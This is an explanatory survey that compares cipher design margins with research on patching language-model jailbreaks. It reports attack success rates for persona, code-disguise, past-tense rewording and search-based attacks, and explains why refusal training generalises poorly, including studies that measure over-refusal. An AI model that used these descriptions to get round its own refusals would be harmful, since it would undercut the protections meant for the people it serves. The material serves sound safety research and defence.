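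Mobile phone networks adopted KASUMI, a modified MISTY1 that Biryukov calls a strengthened version. In 2010 three cryptanalysts showed how to recover its key in less than two hours on one PC, given data encrypted under four related keys. Phone networks do not provide such data, so the attack did not put calls at risk. Still, no published attack on MISTY1 needs so little computation, and the changes may well have made the cipher weaker in this respect.

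Rijmen, who co-wrote the original warning, went on to design Rijndael with Joan Daemen, and it became AES. They also built it to resist known attacks, with bounds like those of Square. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. No useful differential or linear pattern extends beyond four rounds, and the integral attack on Square also works on six rounds of AES.

Cryptanalysts have since improved the attacks but made little progress against the full cipher. When Biryukov wrote his survey in 2003, the best attack on AES-128 covered seven rounds and was perhaps slightly faster than trying every key. Later attacks cut the work for seven rounds to the 2^99 steps that Mouha lists. The best attack on all ten rounds dates from 2011 and needs about 2^126.1 steps and 2^88 blocks of data. In 2002, researchers caused a scare by proposing to write AES as a system of equations and solve it. Such an attack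 might also have defeated extra rounds, but by the time of Biryukov's survey nobody had shown that it worked even on small, meaningful examples.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers recently used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the new attack removes a guessing step from an existing attack on seven rounds, making it 200 to 800 times faster. If the comparison is with the 2^99 attack, the work falls to roughly 2^90. The attack still needs an impractical number of chosen plaintexts. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) considers the result noteworthy but no threat to AES, and thinks the model's failure to find anything stronger may be more significant.

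The same project did more damage to HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme. SC Media reports that the model found a previously unknown symmetry in the scheme that let researchers recover a key for its small challenge version in under four hours on one server. Aumasson adds that a larger version, meant to offer 128 bits of security, now offers at most 108. In November, TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company MiniMax had helped find attacks on other experimental schemes. These schemes are not block ciphers, so the comparison with AES is loose, but AI has so far made more progress against newer designs.

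### Why some ciphers survived

The Nyberg-Knudsen cipher, COCONUT98 and MISTY1 all had mathematical bounds and were still broken, so having a bound does not by itself distinguish the ciphers that survived from those that failed. A bound is more useful when it covers a wider class of attacks. The bounds for AES cover both differential and linear characteristics, whatever path they take through the cipher, while Kim's criteria for s2-DES did not exclude even the best ordinary characteristics. But every bound in these examples left some class of attacks uncovered.

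Using more rounds than a security proof needs helps against attacks the proof doesn't cover. The proof for the Nyberg-Knudsen cipher needs four rounds, and the cipher has only six. AES has six rounds beyond the four its bounds need, and integral attacks stop working before they cover all of them. Preneel and colleagues list several kinds of attack, including higher-order differentials, that work only on ciphers with about eight rounds or fewer.

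Nobody knows how many spare rounds are enough. During the AES competition, Knudsen suggested finding the largest number of rounds that anyone could break faster than by trying every key, then using twice as many. Kelsey and colleagues agreed and wondered whether an even larger multiple might be justified. The table applies this rule to five ciphers, leaving out attacks that are barely faster than trying every key.

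| Cipher | Rounds in the cipher | Rounds attacked | Rounds needed under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyberg-Knudsen | 6 | 6 (1997) | 12 |
| Square | 8 | 6 (1997) | 12 |
| IDEA | 8.5 | 4.5 (1999) | 9 |
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 (2026) | 14 |
| Serpent, 128-bit key | 32 | 10 (2002) | 20 |

Only Serpent, another AES finalist, meets the rule. AES-128 falls four rounds short but has survived so far, so the rule has been more cautious than necessary in this case. NIST accepted a smaller margin in exchange for a faster cipher.

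Extra rounds also do not stop every attack. The slide attack, introduced in 1999, exploits ciphers whose rounds are too similar, and the work it takes does not depend on the number of rounds. Biryukov lists a variant of DES by Lawrie Brown and Jennifer Seberry among the ciphers vulnerable to it. DES rotates its key material by one or two positions in an irregular sequence, while the variant always rotates it by seven. The change introduced a regularity that the slide attack later exploited, which is the kind of harm we would expect if the stronger claim were true. Designers can usually prevent the attack with little extra computation by mixing a different constant into each round.

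Public analysis gives designers a chance to find such problems before people depend on the cipher. NIST ran the AES competition for three years and published the candidates for anyone to attack. Such scrutiny was unusual. In 1998, Preneel and colleagues estimated that none of the designs then in use had received more than one person-year of thorough scrutiny, apparently leaving aside DES, whose design alone had taken 17 person-years. Kelsey and colleagues write that existing attacks tend to work badly at first against a cipher that uses new ideas, then improve as analysts learn where its strength comes from. A new cipher may therefore resist all known attacks only because nobody has studied it for long.

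### The problem with famous failures

The Nyberg-Knudsen cipher and COCONUT98 are well known partly because their security proofs made the breaks surprising, so they are weak evidence of how often ciphers built against known attacks fail. A fairer sample would be ciphers that someone listed before knowing whether they would be broken.

Biryukov reports that nobody had demonstrated a weakness in any of the five AES finalists of 1999 by the end of the competition. But the finalists had been chosen from 15 candidates and came from some of the best cryptographers in the world, so they are better evidence of what careful designers can achieve than of what designers usually achieve.

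The appendix to the 1998 survey is less selective. Ten of its block ciphers appeared after Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990: Blowfish, CAST, IDEA, LOKI'91, MISTY, RC5, SAFER, SHARK, Square and 3-WAY. For ordinary keys, the survey lists attacks on a full version of only two of them, 12-round RC5 and eight-round CAST, the shortest form of that cipher. Both attacks are impractical because they need at least 2^54 chosen plaintexts. On this count, most ciphers designed in the years after differential cryptanalysis were still unbroken.

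The list is biased because some of the ciphers were only a year or two old, and MISTY1 was broken later. The ciphers also received unequal attention. Preneel and colleagues note that cryptanalysts tend to choose targets that are widely used, have a famous designer or look easy. Hundreds of people can therefore find many small breaks in a famous cipher while an obscure one remains unbroken because no one has tried. AI may reduce this bias by making cryptanalysis easy enough to apply to neglected designs.

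## What does a model learn when it is trained on known jailbreaks?

Kwangjo Kim redesigned the S-boxes of DES to meet five written criteria, so Knudsen could look for protections that the criteria left out. Developers who patch a language model against jailbreaks give it examples of the answers they want instead of a list of criteria, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the model learned.

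### Patching a jailbreak

Patching a jailbreak means training the model further on successful attacks paired with refusals. *NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a tool for analysing jailbreaks, describes a quick version. The tool builds each refusal from a common phrase and the name of the relevant category of harm, then updates only the parts of the model that an earlier analysis linked to safety. On a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this took 40 to 55 seconds.

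Training only on refusals could teach a model to refuse everything, so developers often mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, combine the two aims in a single loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. With averages in place of their sums, it is

L(θ) = α · (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, rᵢ; θ) + (1 − α) · (1/m) Σ ℓ(bⱼ, aⱼ; θ)

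Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The first average runs over n harmful inputs x with their refusals r, and the second over m harmless requests b with helpful answers a. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. The loss ℓ on a single example is typically minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the desired answer. It is close to 0 when the model is almost certain to give that answer, and about 4.6 when the probability is 1%.

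### The average and the worst case

A model can have a low average loss and still be very vulnerable to one attack. Suppose a developer has collected 1,000 attacks. Model A refuses 999 of them with probability 99.9%, but refuses the last one only 1% of the time. Model B refuses all 1,000 with probability 99%. The average loss is about 0.006 for A and 0.010 for B, so A looks better by this measure. But A is easier to exploit, because an attacker who uses the last attack succeeds 99% of the time.

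Security depends on the input that works best for the attacker:

W(θ) = max P(harmful answer | x; θ), taken over all possible inputs x

Nobody can compute this maximum by trying every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 inputs of just 20 tokens. The developer's collection is a tiny sample of possible inputs, made up of attacks that somebody has already thought of.

Some forms of adversarial training put a maximum inside the average:

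(1/n) Σ max ℓ(xᵢ + δ, rᵢ; θ), with the maximum taken over the allowed changes δ

The change δ alters the numbers that represent the request inside the model. For each training example, the method searches for the change that does most to prevent a refusal, then trains the model to refuse anyway. This teaches the model to refuse requests whose internal representations are close to those of the training examples, but a request worded very differently may not be close to any of them.

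*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested three adversarially trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, on 100 harmful requests. Three familiar attacks and repeated plain requests succeeded in 0 to 15% of cases, but natural-sounding rewordings written by another language model succeeded in 77 to 94%.

Hu and colleagues then added such rewordings to the training data. At least one of the five kinds of attack still succeeded for 36% of the requests, compared with 77% under the best earlier defense. Training on 16 rewordings per request instead of one cut the success rate of rewording attacks from 54% to 22%. But when the 16 rewordings were ones that rarely worked as attacks, the success rate was 61%, higher than after training on a single effective one.

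The improvement is less general than it may seem, because the same generator produced the rewordings for training and for testing. An attack that randomly alters the text still succeeded in 88% of cases against a version trained on the rewordings without the search over δ. The full method also reduced the model's compliance in a test of excessive caution, from 66% of requests before training to 46% after. One of the earlier methods reduced compliance by the same amount and gave much less protection.

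### Attack wording or harmful request

If the collected attacks share a surface mark, as families A and B did in the earlier example, and the harmless examples lack it, the model can lower its loss by responding to either the mark or the harmful request. A model that responds to the mark behaves differently on new inputs from one that responds to the request.

| Input | A model that learned the surface mark | A model that learned the harmful request |
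|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with the mark | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful request in new wording, without the mark | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless request with the mark | Refuses | Answers |

A real model may learn some of each. A developer can test the last row without inventing a new attack. If the model refuses harmless text that looks like a jailbreak, it has probably learned something about the wording.

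Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found this pattern in defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model has to process. They gave Llama 3 two harmless general-knowledge questions in a single input. After one kind of defence training, its refusal rate rose from 0.5% to 6% for questions in first place and from 4% to 90% for those in second place. Injected instructions often come late in the training examples, so the model had apparently learned to treat a late position as a sign of an attack. Training against prompt injection has a different purpose from refusal training, but a shortcut can lower the average loss in the same way in both.

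Xue and colleagues tested refusal training by taking the harmful requests used in training, removing the harmful part and keeping the rest of the wording. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused about 4% of these harmless versions before refusal training and 71% after it, with most of the training weight on helpful answers. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions until they had little in common with the originals, the model refused 45%. It had learned to refuse partly in response to harmless wording, and it did so less often when the wording was further from the training text.

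The same study shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading. With about 22,000 ordinary harmless requests in the training mix, the model answered at most 1.4% of the requests in each of three harmful test sets, but it also refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. The researchers then replaced the ordinary requests with 248 harmless ones derived from the harmful training examples. Refusals of maths problems dropped to 1%, while attack success rates on the harmful sets rose to between 2% and 8%. Harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones seem to help a model learn which part of a request matters. However, the model trained on the 248 examples still refused 59% of the requests in a benchmark for over-refusal.

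Another approach is to train the model to ignore a jailbreak's wording. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions and trains the model to refuse the jailbreak version the same way it refuses the plain request. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two ways to train for this consistency. Matching the model's answers gave better protection, while matching its internal activity barely changed how often it refused harmless requests. Both methods depend on the collected pairs, so the model could learn to ignore only the kinds of wording they contain.

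### Early explanations

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make refusal conflict with the other two aims. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers a much wider range of text than its safety training, so the model may be able to read a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

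A comparison of two OpenAI models supports the second explanation. When Wei and colleagues submitted encoded harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, and only 3% of the attempts succeeded. The more capable GPT-4 could read the encoding, which its safety training did not cover, and 34% succeeded.

The study also contains what looks like an early example of patching. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. Claude also refused a harmless question in the same role-play format, as we would expect of a model that has learned the surface mark (last row of the table). Other attacks still worked, some on more than 80% of the requests. For each of 32 requests based on the developers' own safety tests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. The researchers used only one harmless question, so the result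 is suggestive, but it fits their conclusion that targeted training is not enough.

If mismatched generalisation were the only problem, broader training data would eventually solve it. Competing objectives would be harder to remove because, according to Wei and colleagues, the conflict comes from what developers train the model to do rather than from a shortage of examples.

A year later, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly affected how answers began. Llama 2 7B Chat began about 96% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. The researchers also compared the probabilities that this model and the version without safety training gave to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

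The opening of an answer was also enough to make a model without safety training look safe. Such a version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but when the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A harmful opening had the opposite effect on a safety-trained model, raising the chance of a harmful continuation from near zero to more than 50%.

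Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it to the training data. People who write refusals for training do not normally start to help with a crime and then change their minds, so the data contains no late refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would come next. When the researchers added examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal, the model became more resistant to several common attacks.

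Later work suggests that safety training need not be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces training in stages and reports that its per-token suppression of harmful answers averaged 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 for standard training on preferences. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, although they appear mainly when researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of an answer. A model may therefore have information that its answer is harmful but not use it to stop.

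### The refusal feature

To look for such information, researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safety training moves the activations for safe and unsafe instructions into separate clusters. One can summarise the separation by averaging the activations for many harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones:

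refusal feature = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

The result is a direction in activation space. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that removing this direction from a model's activations makes the model answer harmful requests, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested whether jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal feature. They applied four kinds of attack to 400 harmful requests on three models and measured how each successful attack shifted the activations. All four shifted the activations away from the refusal feature, much more than chance would explain. When the researchers restored the feature to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working. This second result is the stronger evidence because it shows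 that the attacks depended on this shift to succeed.

The researchers then used this finding to design a training method. While training the model on harmful requests, they sometimes removed the refusal feature, so the model had to learn to refuse without its most obvious sign that a request was harmful. They compared this with ordinary refusal training on the same requests. The table gives success rates for two of the attacks. One uses an automated search to find text to add to a request, and the other uses a second language model to rewrite the request.

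| Model | Attack | Before training | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Computer search | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Rewriting | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Computer search | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Rewriting | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 7B | Computer search | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Rewriting | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.75% |

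The method did not use examples of these attacks, so the gains cannot come from memorising their wording. The models also did not become much more cautious. On a test of harmless requests that sound risky, Llama answered about as many as before, while Mistral answered 88%, down from 92%.

Yu and colleagues call the mechanism universal, but four attacks are too few to establish that. Some of the attacks that still worked against their defence had pushed the model into another language or into slang, very different from the ordinary English instructions the researchers used to calculate the feature. This looks like mismatched generalisation again, now in a defence based on the model's internal activity.

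### Steering and transfer between models

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a shared mechanism in another way. They collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests for four models. For each type that worked well, they calculated a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the activations for a request with the jailbreak and without it. They then subtracted this vector from the activations as the model processed previously successful attacks of various types.

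Vectors from most attack types brought the average success rate down from 100% to below 5%. Random vectors of the same size left it at 57 to 71%, so simply disturbing the model does not explain the effect. One exception was a vector from attacks that imitate encyclopedia articles, which left success rates of 10% and 13% on two of the models.

Yet a vector can stop many attacks even if those attacks have different causes. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions. The directions differed considerably, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. If subtracting a jailbreak vector also pushes a model towards refusal in general, it could block attacks that work in different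 ways.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 inputs from 20 models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. Attacks that were strong against one model tended to work against another if the two represented text in similar ways, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

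The researchers also trained some models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests. This made the models' representations more alike and increased the transfer of jailbreaks between them, so similarity seems to be a cause of transfer and not just a correlate. The version presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona-based attacks transfer far more often than cipher-based ones.

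These results help explain why one jailbreak can work on many models. They provide much less evidence about whether many jailbreaks work in the same way on one model, which is what matters for patching. For example, two models could share ten separate weaknesses. Attacks on all ten would transfer between the models, but fixing one weakness would leave the other nine in place.

### Detectors that fail on new attacks

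Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found evidence for separate mechanisms. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the input alone whether an attack would succeed. Guessing would have been right half the time. On attack types in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the five models and at least 70% of the time for the other two.

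The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks and, leaving out one at a time, trained probes on the other nine. On the missing attack, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing, which means they had learned a pattern that tended to give the wrong answer for the new attack. Mistral, which had little safety training, was an exception.

The probes may have failed partly because they had to predict whether an attack would succeed. Attack methods differed widely in how often they worked, so a probe could score well on familiar types by recognising the method and learning its success rate. This would not help with a new method, even if all the attacks suppressed the same refusal feature. The experiment shows that signs of success differ between attacks, but it does not rule out that the attacks have something in common.

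Other evidence counts against a single mechanism. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies several directions that affect refusal independently. Removing any one of them lets more harmful requests through than removing a random direction, although directions found later in the search have weaker effects.

### Several routes to a harmful answer

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile most of these findings. It separates a model's recognition of harm from its tendency to refuse, using one direction for each. On Llama 3.1 8B, a persona attack suppressed refusal but left the sign of harm in place. Rewriting the request suppressed the sign of harm but left refusal active, and disguising it as program code suppressed both. The persona attack resembles competing objectives, since the model answers even though the sign of harm remains, while the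 code attack looks more like mismatched generalisation.

Some of the apparent disagreement may be about terminology. Yu and colleagues measured their refusal feature at the end of the user's request, roughly where Chua and colleagues measured recognition of harm. Yu and colleagues' "refusal feature" may therefore include much of what Chua and colleagues call harmfulness.

Chua and colleagues found that signs of harm reappeared for all three attacks once the model was writing its answer, though they were weaker for the code attack. They trained models to activate the harm and refusal directions together, both when reading a request and when writing an answer. The average success rate of four attacks fell to less than a quarter of its previous level on two models. *Steering Beyond the Support* also works on internal states, but it uses no example attacks and instead simulates the states that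 jailbreaks produce. Its defence kept attack success rates mostly below 5% on six families.

The studies of shared mechanisms and the studies of failed detectors mostly measure different things. Several attacks can weaken the same signal in different ways. Restoring that signal stops all of them, but a detector that has learned to recognise one of those ways misses the others. Ordinary patching could teach a model either to strengthen the shared signal or to recognise the collected attacks, because both can bring the average loss close to zero.

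## Do models trained on some jailbreaks refuse others?

Models trained on some jailbreaks often refuse others, but tests differ greatly in how new those other jailbreaks are. Models do best when a new harmful request comes in a disguise they saw in training. Results are mixed for families of jailbreaks held out of training, some of which closely resemble the attacks the models were trained on.

### New requests in a familiar disguise

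Refusal training fails most clearly on requests simply reworded in the past tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that this rewording, with up to 20 attempts per request, defeated refusal training in several models. On GPT-4o, it raised the attack success rate from 1% to 88%.

The same study compared this attack with an older one, in which a computer search finds text to add to a request. GPT-4o resisted the older attack much better than the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it was no better at resisting the rewording. As scored by a stricter judge, the older attack's success rate fell from 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1% on GPT-4o, while the rewording's rose from 47% to 65%. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o against the older attack, though the improvement could have other causes.

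To repair GPT-3.5 Turbo, Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained it on 394 rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, along with ordinary conversations. They tested it on 50 other harmful requests reworded the same way, and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics. Every version of the training data had the same number of refusals, so a smaller share of refusals means more ordinary conversations.

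| Refusals as a share of the training data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The repaired version that stopped every attack also refused 22% of the harmless requests. Another version refused only 6% of them but still let through about a quarter of the attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve this trade-off.

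The repaired model refused requests it had never seen, so it had not simply memorised its training examples. But every attack in the test used the rewording it had trained on, so only the requests were new, which is the mildest degree of novelty. The increase in over-refusal also suggests that part of the gain came because the model became more cautious about sensitive topics in general. A second grammatical rewording had succeeded on 25% of requests against the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the study gives no result for it after the repair.

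Consistency training covers more kinds of jailbreak at once. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* applied several kinds to harmful requests from a standard dataset and kept the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. The paper then trained the model either to answer the disguised request with its own refusal of the plain one, or to match its internal activations on the two. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

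| Training | Attack success, first set | Attack success, second set | Over-refusal, first set | Over-refusal, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Matching answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |

Matching answers gave strong protection, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the requests in the second harmless set, which resemble jailbreaks in style. The researchers had added no harmless examples to prevent this, and they report that gentler settings caused fewer of these refusals but also protected less. The harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, so the smaller differences in over-refusal may be due to chance. The benefit also varied between models. On Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, 33.7% of the attacks in the first set still succeeded, down from 88.8%.

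These attack sets mix jailbreak types the model saw in training with types it did not, and the study gives a single success rate for both. With an overall rate of 2.9%, the rate on the unseen types could be as high as 29% if they made up a tenth of the set, but no higher than about 6% if they made up half.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* changes what the model learns from. The earlier method trains on refusals written in advance. The newer one lets the model answer the disguised request during training, and has a frozen copy of the original model score that answer as if the request had been plain. For each token of the answer, the difference is

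δ = log p(token | disguised request; model in training) − log p(token | plain request; frozen copy)

Suppose the model in training gives a token of a harmful answer a probability of 50%, while the frozen copy, given the plain request, gives it 0.1%. The difference between the log probabilities is log 500, or about 6.2, and training makes the token less likely. When the model treats both requests alike, the differences are close to zero.

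The researchers tested the method on 100 new harmful requests that a second language model had rewritten to disguise them, as in the training data. On three models, the attack success rate fell from 32%, 38% and 36% to 0%, 0% and 1%. The earlier method did almost as well, with 0%, 4% and 0%, but it reduced one model's accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The newer method did much less damage. Both methods depend on the model already refusing the plain request, since a model that answers it would learn to answer the disguised version too.

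### Attack families left out of training

A model can learn to refuse plain harmful requests without learning to refuse jailbreaks. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had no safety training and trained it on 800 plain harmful requests with refusals and 2,500 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The model then refused new plain requests reliably but did poorly on four held-out families of jailbreak. A larger training set of 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones helped with some of the families.

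The researchers suspected that the model could recognise these attacks but still failed to refuse them. They sampled up to 128 answers to each attack and judged the model by the best one. The attack success rate fell by 60% on average, and to below 10% for two of the families. This test is lenient, because a model that refuses an attack only 3% of the time has about a 98% chance of refusing at least once in 128 answers. The result shows that the model could refuse, but a user normally sees only one answer.

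To explain the failure, they borrowed an inequality from the theory of learning when the test data differ from the training data. Stated informally, it is

error on new attacks ≤ error on training attacks + d + λ

Here d measures how differently the model represents the two groups of attacks, and λ is the error that the best model of the same type would still make. More examples of the same kind mainly reduce the first term. In the model's activations, the held-out attacks were mixed in with harmless requests rather than near the plain harmful ones, so d was large. The inequality only sets an upper limit on the error, so a large d removes the guarantee of low error but does not prove that a model will fail.

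Training a model on one family of jailbreaks may not help it refuse another either. R2D2's developers trained the model against jailbreaks made by an automated search for text to add to a request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's rewording still succeeded on 98% of the harmful requests, compared with 23% when they asked directly.

*AttentionSwitch*, from November 2026, reports much better results. Its method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and scales the outputs of some attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Training selects a fifth of the heads and sets how the input determines each one's scaling factor, which ranges from 1/5 to 5. The scaling applies only while the model reads the request.

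The researchers trained this defence on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. The harmful ones were split equally between plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and attacks found by one computer search method. They tested five models on these three types of attack and six others left out of the training. On average, the models rejected 71.2% of the attacks without the defence and 96.58% with it. Over-refusal rose from 8.6% to 10.1%.

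The figures for OpenChat 3.5, the weakest of the five models without a defence, show how the gains were spread.

| Attack | In the training data? | Rejected without defence | Rejected with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Yes | 68.5% | 99.1% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | Yes | 48.9% | 74.0% |
| Computer search, one method | Yes | 35.3% | 94.9% |
| Computer search, five other methods (average) | No | 41.2% | 94.8% |
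| Rewriting by a second language model | No | 30.2% | 82.1% |

The defended model rejected the held-out rewriting attack more often than the handwritten jailbreaks, even though its training data included handwritten jailbreaks. Leaving an attack out of the training data did not by itself make it harder to stop.

When the researchers trained the defence only on harmful requests without jailbreaks, it rejected 96.44% of attacks, and over-refusal was 10.32%. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training data raised the rejection rate by 0.14 percentage points, or about 15 of the 10,575 attacks across the five models. The defence did almost as well without seeing any jailbreaks, so it is very unlikely to have learned to recognise particular ones.

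The experiment in which Llama learned from plain requests and failed on jailbreaks started from a different model, which may explain why its result seems to contradict this one. *AttentionSwitch* used chat models that already refused most attacks, and trained them on refusals they already produced. Fifteen examples may be enough to strengthen an existing behavior, even if they would be too few to create one. The training method also matters. In the same comparison, models given ordinary refusal training on the same 30 examples rejected 96.14% of attacks, but then answered only about a quarter of harmless requests.

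A developer can also generate new attacks during training. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), who include several of the researchers behind the Llama experiment, tried this in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* with two models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with strategies taken from ten papers on jailbreaks, examines its failed attempts and proposes new strategies. The researchers then train the defender, which already had a strong defence, to refuse the attacks that succeeded, and repeat the process.

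They measured progress on 100 harmful requests outside the training data, giving the attacker eight attempts at each. In the first round, practice raised the attacker's success rate from 55% to 73%, and refusal training then cut it to 4%. In the second round, the attacker raised its rate to 9% and the defender reduced it to 7%. Fiction and role play fell from about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first round to less than 5% in the second, while technical and indirect wording became more common.

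The same attacker model produced both the training attacks and the test attacks, although the study calls the test attacks unseen. A better test used five attacks that did not appear in the ten papers. Four of them succeeded less than 4% of the time against the original defender, which left little room for improvement. The success rate of the fifth, which adjusts its text to the target, fell from 100% to 96% after the first round and to 38% after the second. The 100% figure comes from a set of fixed rules, whereas a language model judged that most of the same attempts had failed.

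It is unclear whether the training made the defender refuse more harmless requests. The researchers included a standard over-refusal test in its training data to discourage needless refusals, but they don't give an over-refusal rate in their main results. Average performance on tests of general ability stayed at about 56%, although accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75% to 68%.

### Training on a written policy

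All these methods leave the model to infer from examples which requests it should refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly. OpenAI first takes a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, and trains it to be helpful without using safety data. It then gives the model prompts with the relevant part of a written safety policy, and collects its answers along with reasoning that refers to the policy. Next, it removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well with a second model, which is given the policy.

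A model trained this way might recognise that a disguised request breaks a rule even if the disguise is new. OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. It also reports that the method showed "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios". But the training prompts are sorted into safety categories, so the model practises applying the policy only to the situations those prompts cover.

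The grammatical rewording from 2024 also worked on these models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it succeeded on 78% of harmful requests against o1-preview and 84% against o1-mini, or 50% for both by the stricter judge. These figures overstate the danger, because many of the answers were too general to help a criminal much. Summaries of the models' reasoning often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the models then treated the rewording as a reason to answer.

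The researchers who had trained Llama on plain requests ran into a similar problem when they tried written guidelines. They had a language model write out its reasoning under the guidelines, including a score for how safe it was to continue, and kept only the reasoning that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal for training. In early trials, the model gave sensible scores but sometimes ignored them in its final answer, so they added a rule that the answer must follow from the score. They report that the finished method considerably improved resistance to held-out jailbreaks. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether models can reason robustly about safety in varied and hostile situations.

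### How new were the held-out attacks?

Holding a family of jailbreaks out of training is a weaker test when the training data includes similar jailbreaks. Five of the six held-out types in *AttentionSwitch* are computer searches guided by the model's gradients, which indicate how a change to the input would affect the output. The search in the training data also uses gradients this way. The experiment with plain requests alone is more convincing because it removes this overlap.

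Some of the held-out attacks were also too weak to test a defence well. Without a defence, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 94.5% of plain harmful requests, and it rejected 95.3% and 97.4% of the attacks from two of the held-out searches, so adding the attack text did not help the attacker. A defence deserves little credit for stopping such attacks, but they count as much towards the average as attacks that work.

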